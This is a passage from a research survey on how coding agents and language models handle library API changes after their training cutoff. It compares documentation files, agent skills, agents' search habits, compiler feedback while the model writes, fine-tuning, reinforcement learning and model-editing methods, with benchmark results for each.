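The original instruction had been enough for a task about the same change whose name included both "proxy" and "middleware", but when the request was in everyday language, the agent went back to the file name it remembered. The strongest instruction worked because it supplied the one fact the agent lacked, that something had changed. This result comes from six runs of a single task, and the instruction has a drawback: an agent that distrusts its memory will also read pages about things that have stayed the same.

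Since version 16.2, released in March 2026, Next.js (2026) has shipped its documentation inside the installed package, so the documentation matches the installed version. This avoids the risk of a search tool returning pages for the wrong version. For projects on older versions, a separate command downloads the matching pages.

From version 16.3, the Next.js development server, which runs a site on the developer's own computer, checks whether an agent is present. If so, it adds a short block to AGENTS.md under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", with an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing any code. Next.js has withdrawn its skills for general knowledge of the framework but kept those for long jobs, such as moving a whole site to a new caching system. It has also rewritten some error messages to list the possible fixes and link to pages meant for agents. These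 messages help an agent that skipped the documentation only if its code causes an error.

The method may be harder to apply to a whole project. A typical project depends on dozens of libraries, and if each added a block to AGENTS.md, the file would become long and the agent would have many warnings to consider.

### Google's test of a skill

After Google replaced the software development kit (SDK) that programs use to reach its Gemini models, the models kept writing code for the old one. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, describe a skill that lists the current SDKs and models, gives a short example for each SDK, and links to the documentation. They tested it on 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's share of successful answers rose from 28.2% without the skill to 96.6% with it.

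An answer failed if it used an old SDK, so the 96.6% is the share of answers that chose the right library. The code in some of those answers may not have worked.

Google's skill did much better than Vercel's, perhaps because the model could notice it more easily in Google's test. The prompts asked for code that uses Gemini, which matched the skill's description, and the model had only two tools, one to open the skill and one to fetch web pages. Vercel's agent worked in a whole project with many other things to read. Vercel and Google each tested their own remedy on their own product, so both results probably show larger gains than most developers would see.

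McDonald gave more results in a June 2026 talk, included in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*. The Gemini 2.5 models never used the new SDK without the skill. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded about half the time, and its success rate rose to 70% after the team removed links to two technical specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each. An agent that opened both had over 160,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text in its prompt. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on more than 70% of prompts without the skill and about 90% with it. McDonald attributes the improvement to the model's later cutoff and to extra training on the SDK, though he pointed out that the extra training doesn't help developers of other libraries.

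Skills can go out of date too. An installed copy doesn't change until the user runs an update command, and the user gets no warning that it is old, so an agent could follow instructions for last year's SDK. Google also offers a server that gives agents its current documentation. Google's *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* reports a 96.3% pass rate when an agent has both the server and skills, with 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than a plain prompt. Most of that saving probably comes from having fewer wrong answers. If the plain prompt succeeded 28% of the time, each attempt with the tools would have used about a quarter more tokens than a plain-prompt attempt.

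### How agents search a library

Vercel's agent was not unusual in leaving its documentation unread. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents do when they have a library's source code, examples and documentation in a folder and no internet connection. Its benchmark, LibraryUseBench, has 242 programming problems and 15 established libraries, including pandas, in four languages. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna four prompts, ranging from a minimal one that only asked it to use the library and write little code to a default one with detailed steps for searching the folder.

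| | Minimal prompt | Low | Medium | Default prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Never opened the library | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Read documentation or examples before writing | 13% | 88% | 87% | 100% |
| Library files read, on average | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Useful parts of the library that it never saw | 36% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| Tests passed | 85.9% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

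"Useful parts" are the functions and types that an expert's solution used. With the minimal prompt, the model only listed the library's files or checked its version in a further 24% of attempts. It skipped the folder only for well-known libraries, including pandas, where it did so in 76% of attempts. In 92% of these cases, it still imported the library from memory.

Reading more did not raise the share of tests passed, but it made the programs shorter because the model found functions that handled more of the task. The lack of improvement makes sense for libraries the model already knows well, and agents with no library at all passed 86.4% of the tests in another part of the study. Orlanski and colleagues did not test changed versions of the libraries, where relying on memory would be riskier, so the figures describe the agents' habits but don't measure the harm from outdated knowledge.

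When the agents did search, 64% to 87% of their search terms looked like the names of functions or types, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task, so they were mostly checking names they already remembered. That works if a function has kept its name and only its parameters have changed, because the search leads to the current signature. It works badly after a renaming. After Next.js changed "middleware" to `proxy.ts`, its documentation had no file with "middleware" in its name, so an agent that searched for the old name found nothing. Next.js fixed this by adding a page under the old name that points to the new one, and other libraries could easily do the same.

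Agents also stop searching too soon. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna read 2 library files per problem instead of 15 and passed 51% of the tests instead of 85%. In one problem, it searched a text-search library for word stemming (treating "run" and "running" as the same word) but displayed only the first 100 lines of results. It missed the relevant lines further down, concluded that the library had no stemming, and scored zero. All six attempts at medium or high effort used the built-in feature. An incomplete search can therefore be worse than no search, because it gives the agent apparent evidence for a wrong conclusion.

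Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score of the eight models tested and read the fewest library files, 1.4 per attempt compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Better memory of the libraries probably explains both results, but it also means that a strong model may be less likely to notice a change made after its training cutoff.

### What agents do after an error

In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in 557 real sessions with coding agents. Of about 95,000 actions, only 3,033 involved documentation, and 40 of those involved an API reference. The documentation that agents read and wrote was mostly instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, and their own working notes.

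After a failed test, build or command, the agents read documentation first in 109 of 2,034 cases (5.4%). They read code first in 31% of cases and repeated the same action in 20%. A fix followed in 7 of the 11 documentation cases with a known outcome, but 11 cases are too few to compare with the other responses.

These figures understate how much agents look up, because Gao and Chen counted only documentation files inside the project, not web pages or the descriptions inside a library's source code. Many of the errors would also have had nothing to do with library versions, and Gao and Chen didn't have people check how their software classified the documents. Still, agents rarely went to a project's documentation after an error, so library developers would do better to put the information agents need at that point in the error message.

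An agent can often complete a task without knowing about the relevant library function. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, gave eight models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a long-established web framework. Each task centered on one Rails function that the description didn't name. The models used that function in only 8% to 35% of runs, and otherwise usually wrote their own version. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 92% of its runs. Across all models, 92% of runs that used the function succeeded, compared with 87% of runs with hand-written replacements. Extra documentation made GPT-5.6 Luna use the Rails functions more often but hardly changed its score.

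Unfamiliarity with Rails therefore reduced these models' accuracy only a little, because the hand-written code also worked, but it left the developers with more code to maintain. Older approaches failed more often in Vercel's tasks, partly because some changes, like the renamed file, allowed only one way to do the job.

### Compiler feedback while the model writes

In Rust, an agent can find wrong calls without looking anything up, because the compiler checks every call against the installed library. But agents normally write a whole file before they compile it, so a wrong call near the top may have shaped everything below it, and the agent gets a long list of errors at once.

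Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues run the compiler while the model is still writing. A compiler rejects unfinished code, so their software first completes it with placeholders that fit any type. Suppose a library's `fetch` function used to take three inputs and now takes two. The model remembers the old form and has written this much:

```rust
fn load(url: &str) -> Page {
    fetch(url, 30, tr
```

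The software turns this into a complete program, in which `hole()` is the placeholder:

```rust
fn load(url: &str) -> Page {
    fetch(url, 30, hole());
    hole()
}
```

The compiler reports that `fetch` takes two inputs. The model receives this message, which refers to its own unfinished code, and can correct the line before writing anything that depends on it. If a library change instead adds a required input, the error appears slightly later, because the software fills in missing inputs until the model closes the brackets, in case the model is about to write them. The software also checks that a function exists only after the model has finished writing its name.

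The method has to avoid false alarms, since a wrong error message would push the model away from correct code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved for a small, simplified version of Rust that their approach never rejects code that the model could still complete correctly. For the full language, they support this claim with case-by-case arguments, not a formal proof.

Experiments with seven models, some commercial and some open, compared giving the model feedback as it writes Rust code with the usual method, in which the compiler checks the finished file and the model revises it. One of the two test sets, UpdatedAPI, uses 30 Rust projects that need library changes made after the models' training cutoffs. The other consists of translations from C to Rust. In most combinations of model and test set, feedback during writing left fewer programs that failed to compile and more that worked correctly.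 Checking and revising finished files is already much of what a Rust agent does today, so this gain is in addition to what that method provides.

Neither kind of feedback helps with behavioural changes, because the code compiles.

### Scores in the autumn of 2026

Vercel's result from January no longer holds for the strongest models. Next.js publishes scores for current agents, with and without the documentation that AGENTS.md points to. The percentages are consistent with a set of 28 tasks. The table shows selected scores from early November 2026, with some older models for comparison.

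| Model | Last tested | Without documentation | With documentation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Autumn 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Autumn 2026 | 93% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Autumn 2026 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Autumn 2026 | 82% | 100% |
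| Kimi K2.7 Code | Autumn 2026 | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 57% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April 2026 | 36% | 64% |

Five of the 16 current agents solved every task without documentation. For most of the others, documentation added 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April. The cheaper models gained the most, so it is probably still worth giving them documentation.

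The older scores are not directly comparable with recent ones, because Next.js does not rerun models that newer models have replaced, and it counts tasks added after their last test as failures. No model last tested before September scored above 75%, even with documentation, so some may have solved every task that existed at the time. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because missing tasks lower both scores equally.

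The scoring is also generous because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt would pass it about 94% of the time.

Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a similar set of tests for another web framework, reports first attempts separately. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 solved all the tasks, 97% of them on the first try. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97%, but only 84% on the first try. Nuxt doesn't specify whether the agents had access to documentation.

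Most of the improvement on the Next.js tasks probably comes from later training data. In January, the functions in Next.js 16 were too new for the models. Claude Fable 5.1 has a training cutoff of June 2026, and by then people had been publishing documentation and code for these functions for months. The tasks have been public since at least January, so some models may also have trained on them.

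A perfect score therefore means that the strongest agents can now use Next.js 16 correctly. It is weak evidence of how they would handle a library that makes a breaking change this month, because that change is as new to Claude Fable 5.2 as Next.js 16 was to January's models. The developer yahhi tested something closer to that situation in November 2026, and the agents often installed an old version of a recently changed library.

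## Updating the model's weights after a library changes

Documentation in the prompt doesn't change the model, so every new request has to include it again. The alternative is to change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the documentation of a changed function, and the share of tasks in which it used the change correctly rose only from 3.2% to 3.6%. Training on two worked examples raised that share to 29.4%, but the model's score on ordinary programming problems fell from 67.1% to 37.3%.

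### Three ways to change a model

Further training, or fine-tuning, continues the original training on a small set of new text, such as release notes or programs that use the new function. Most of the studies use a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the updated model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a $B$ and $A$ of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Developers can keep this addition, called an adapter, in a separate file and remove it later.

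In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. ReCode uses this method to train a model to follow a library update described in the prompt. The model gets better at using documentation, but it still needs the documentation for each change.

Model editing is meant to change one piece of a model's knowledge without affecting the rest. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and PMET alter the weights in a few layers where researchers expect the fact to be stored. GRACE instead keeps the weights fixed and adds a lookup table, which overrides the model's internal values when a prompt resembles one used in the edit.

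### Testing whether the model uses the change

CodeUpdateArena contains 161 changes to 54 functions from seven Python packages, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Liu and colleagues used only invented changes, because real ones would soon appear in the training data of newer models. GPT-4 proposed each change and wrote the new function, usually by wrapping extra code around the original. It also wrote at least three programming tasks for each change, 670 in total.

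In one case, NumPy's `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort a list, gains an option called `reverse` for sorting from highest to lowest. The real function has no such option. These two functions do the same job under the invented version:

```python
import numpy as np

def with_update(scores):
    return np.argsort(scores, reverse=True)

def without_update(scores):
    return np.argsort(-scores)
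```

An ordinary test accepts both `with_update` and `without_update`, so it can't show whether the model has learned the change. Liu and colleagues therefore run each answer with both the old and new versions of `argsort`. To count, an answer must pass every test with the new version and fail at least one with the old. `with_update` counts because the old `argsort` rejects `reverse`, while `without_update` doesn't because it works with both versions. They call this score UPass.

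Three open models were trained on one change at a time. The training set had two solved tasks for that change, each repeated, and two for an unrelated change. The test used other tasks for the same change. The table gives UPass@1 in percent, except in the last two columns, which give Pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

| Model | No update | Documentation in the prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples | HumanEval before | HumanEval after training on examples |
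| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (v1) | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 | 67.1 | 37.3 |

Training on the documentation alone was the worst choice, since it brought no gains and lowered HumanEval scores by 9 to 11 points. Training on examples worked much better than putting the documentation in the prompt, but only for these small models. With the documentation in the prompt and no further training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% and GPT-4 scored 34.1%.

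The gain from training on examples would probably be smaller in practice, because GPT-4 wrote the training and test tasks for each change in the same way. In a smaller experiment with DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, training only on examples of unrelated changes raised UPass@1 from 2.6% to 9.6%, compared with 34.8% when the training included the tested change. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning what this kind of task looks like.

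### Limiting the damage

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects both how well a model learns an update and how much its general coding ability suffers. In CodeUpdateArena, training on examples worked better than putting documentation in the prompt only at fairly high learning rates. For DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, those rates also lowered HumanEval scores the most.

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, used a learning rate fifty times lower. They also trained the model to prefer the new answer over the old one, because ordinary training can make both more likely when the two share most of their text. They measure the preference as

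$$m = \ln p(\text{new answer}) - \ln p(\text{old answer})$$

If the new answer has a probability of 0.6 and the old one 0.3, the margin $m$ is about 0.7, and the model prefers the new answer. A small margin could disappear in the next round of training, so the CoRSA method enlarges it. It also looks for weights at which small later changes do little harm.

On CodeUpdateArena, Qwen3 4B scored 15.4% with the documentation in its prompt, 17.7% after ordinary LoRA training and 20.4% after CoRSA. Its HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 58.5% with LoRA and 59.2% with CoRSA, much smaller drops than those of two of the three models in the original study. Even after CoRSA, the model got about four out of five CodeUpdateArena tasks wrong.

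Training also needs examples, which a new release may not have yet. *To See is Not to Master* gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of ndonnx, a library first released in 2024, and asked it for 200 training examples. Of these, 46% had obvious runtime errors, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions. The paper therefore proposes a method that builds harder examples from simpler ones and discards those that fail a syntax check, automatically written tests or a final review. Training on the remaining examples raised pass rates by 13.5 to 31.7 points over the same models without training or documentation. Training on unfiltered examples raised Pass@1 by less than 10 points. Because these libraries were new to the models, training did not have to replace outdated knowledge, as it would for a changed function.

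### Memorising an API and using it

An experiment from August 2026 partly explains why training on documentation achieves so little. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 possible values. A small range of numbers rounds to each value, and the training moves a weight only within that range. Rounding the updated weights again gives back the released file exactly, so developers can withdraw an update by subtracting it.

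In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models on the function signatures in cyclopts, a Python library for command-line programs, after checking that the models didn't already know it. The training text listed each signature three times. The training loss fell to 0.33, equivalent to a perplexity of about 1.4, so the models had nearly memorised the listings. But when asked for a function's first, second or third parameter, the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 2.7% of the time.

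They then added the same facts in ordinary sentences. For a made-up function, the difference would look like this:

```
resize(image, width, height)

The parameters of resize are, in order, image, width and height.
resize takes image first, then width, then height.
```

Accuracy rose to 35%, 31% and 31% for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though the added sentences did not use the wording of the test questions. A model that has learned to complete a signature from its beginning apparently can't always pick out one part of it, and repeating the facts in different forms helps. This is probably also why examples worked better than documentation in CodeUpdateArena.

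A model that can answer questions about parameters may still be unable to use them in code. Liu and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the models ranked possible parameter names in a half-written call, they put the right one first in 29% to 38% of cases, compared with 14% to 19% before training and 10.6% by chance. When they had to write a call that set only a given parameter, they scored close to zero. They also failed this test on Python's standard library, which they had learned in ordinary training, so the test can't show how well they learned cyclopts. It is still unknown whether the training would help a model write working programs.

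Training loss can also fall without much gain in accuracy. When the researchers taught a model eight Python libraries one at a time, its accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on the libraries where it had started below 28%. On the library it already knew best, where it started at 31.1%, accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, although the training loss fell normally.

### Reinforcement learning with the update in the prompt

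*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow documentation they are given instead of learning particular changes. The researchers collected 1,786 examples of real changes from the release notes of nine Python libraries. For each example, GPT-4 wrote a program using the old API and an equivalent one using the new API, and five students with a software background reviewed the programs. During training, the model saw the old program and a description of the change, and had to write the new program.

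The reward comes from a formula, and the training never runs the code. If $s$ is the similarity between the model's program and the reference, from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 3.5s - 1.5 & \text{if the syntax is valid} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program with a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.65, and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets −0.1. The format of the answer adds or subtracts another 1. Wu and colleagues chose not to use tests because they wanted to reward the conversion, not general programming skill.

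Giving partial credit mattered because the training algorithm compares eight answers to the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for one answer, its influence on training depends on

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the reward rule requires an exact match and none of the eight answers is exact, all the valid answers get the same reward, so the model can't learn which was better. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gained 7.4 points on CodeUpdateArena with the similarity reward and 1.1 points with the exact-match reward.

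The table shows the results in percent, using the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena Pass@1 | HumanEval+ |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | ReCode | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | None | 59.1 | 71.3 |
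| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (v1.5) | ReCode | 63.6 | 68.9 |

ReCode did better than fine-tuning on the same examples, and lowered scores on ordinary problems by only 2.4 points. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B beat the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, which scored 75.7% without this training. The test used invented library changes instead of the real ones covered in training, so memorising the training data could not explain the gain.

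These scores are much higher than those in the original CodeUpdateArena study, mainly because Wu and colleagues counted any program that passed the tests instead of using UPass. They had also corrected some faulty tasks. In the original study, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 with the documentation in its prompt passed the tests on 50.9% of tasks, but met the UPass conditions on only 11.8%. Some of the ReCode gains could therefore come from programs that pass the tests without using the change.

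There is some evidence that the models did learn to use the changes. In one task, the invented update lets Python's `math.degrees` convert from gradians, a unit in which a right angle is 100. The untrained model did not use the update and wrote its own formula, which turns 100 gradians into 45 degrees instead of 90. The trained model called `math.degrees(angle, unit)`. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect on NovelAPIBench, where an answer passes only if it calls the right function.

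### Editing a single API

Two studies from November 2025 tested model editing on API changes. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) applied seven editing methods to CodeLlama 7B, CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. They invented changes to 140 functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`, adding a required input or swapping the order of two inputs. They then ran the models' code with the changed functions in place of the real ones.

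A problem counted as solved if one of five attempts passed the tests, even if the passing program avoided the changed function. The best three methods (GRACE, a variant of it, and a restricted form of fine-tuning) solved 34% to 48% of the problems where the unedited model would have used that function, but they solved only 13% to 19% of the problems using its new form. With GRACE, for example, CodeLlama solved 41%, including 28% where it avoided the function.

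On problems chosen to have no other solution, no edited model solved more than 20%, while the unedited models solved 40% to 80% with the original functions. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only ten such problems, so 20% means two. Still, the seven methods did badly on all three models. On problems involving functions that had not changed, the best three methods kept 80% to 94% of the original performance, while ROME, MEMIT and PMET kept 28% to 91%.

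Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, were more successful. They edited smaller models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, to replace real deprecated functions from the list of 145 pairs that Wang and colleagues collected. They kept only prompts for which the model always wrote the deprecated call, which left more than 900 prompts per model. The table gives the percentage of lines completed by Qwen2.5-Coder 3B that contain the right function name.

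| Method | Prompt used for the edit | Same prompt, rewritten | Different code, same function | Unrelated code |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| Replacing names in the output | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

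AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that makes larger changes to the more important layers. It learned the new names well but damaged half of the model's answers on unrelated code. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by choosing which layers to change. For each layer $i$ with $n$ adjustable weights $w_{ij}$, they calculated

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}\right)^2$$

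where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the new function name. A high $S_i$ means that small changes in the layer have a large effect on that prediction. Their method, AdaLoRA-L, leaves alone the layers that score highly for every function and edits those that matter mainly for the one in question. An edit takes about four seconds, and HumanEval scores stayed within a point of the original.

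The last row shows the program from Wang and colleagues that replaces deprecated names after the model writes them. It handled different code better than editing did, and it didn't change unrelated answers. It also works with models whose weights the user can't change, but each completion takes about twice as long.

### Why the two editing studies disagree

In both studies, ROME, MEMIT and PMET worked badly for code. These methods were built for facts such as which city a landmark is in, and function calls lack that simple structure. The studies' results differ on how much the better methods can achieve, partly because Lin and colleagues never ran the code. When they required the whole line to match the original programmer's, AdaLoRA-L's score on different code fell to between 10% and 21%, depending on the model. That rule rejects some correct lines, but checking only the function's name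 accepts some wrong ones. For example, `torch.linalg.svd`, which replaces `torch.svd` in the study, returns one of its results in a different form.

The models also started with different knowledge. All the functions in the second study were deprecated before the training cutoffs of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma, so these models had probably seen both names and the edit only had to change which one they preferred. Chhetri and colleagues asked models to learn invented changes that contradicted nearly everything in their training data. Lin and colleagues call such changes unrealistic, which is fair for a basic part of Python such as `tuple`, but a real change released after the cutoff is just as new to the model. The second study is therefore better evidence on correcting old habits, and the first on learning new changes.

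GRACE's lookup table gave Qwen2.5-Coder the right name on the prompts used for the edits but had almost no effect on other code, which is also why it did so little harm.

### Updates that accumulate

Chhetri and colleagues counted 200 API changes in pandas between versions 1.0 and 1.5. A useful method would have to handle many changes in many libraries, so they also applied their edits one after another to the same model. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or a fourth method, MALMEN, then solved no problems, not even those about unchanged functions. One model only repeated "def", the Python keyword that starts a function. Models edited with GRACE did best, solving 52% to 58% of problems about changed functions, although these percentages include solutions that don't use the changed function.

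Other studies tested updates to facts rather than APIs. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on one set of changed facts and then on another. After the second round, 17.1% of the old facts came back with LoRA and 7.7% with CoRSA. In the *In-Cell Learning* experiments, Liu and colleagues taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model six sets of facts in turn. At the end, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. When half of each round's training text came from the earlier sets, it retained 84.8% but learned less from each new set, with recall immediately after training falling from 54.8% for the first set to 18.5% for the sixth.

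### Projects that need different versions

Changing a model's weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. After an edit that favours `torch.linalg.svd`, the model will tend to suggest it even in a project pinned to a PyTorch version that doesn't have it. LibEvoBench found that models confuse versions even after ordinary training. None of these studies tested whether an updated model can still write code for the old version. They checked for damage using general programming problems or unrelated functions.

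A team could train a separate adapter for each version of a library and load the one that matches the project's dependency file. That would be manageable for a single library, but a whole project would require combining many adapters without the interference that appeared when edits accumulated.

ReCode avoids part of this problem because the prompt includes the relevant change, so one model can serve projects on different versions. But all its training examples convert old code to new. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model can follow documentation for a version older than the one it knows best.
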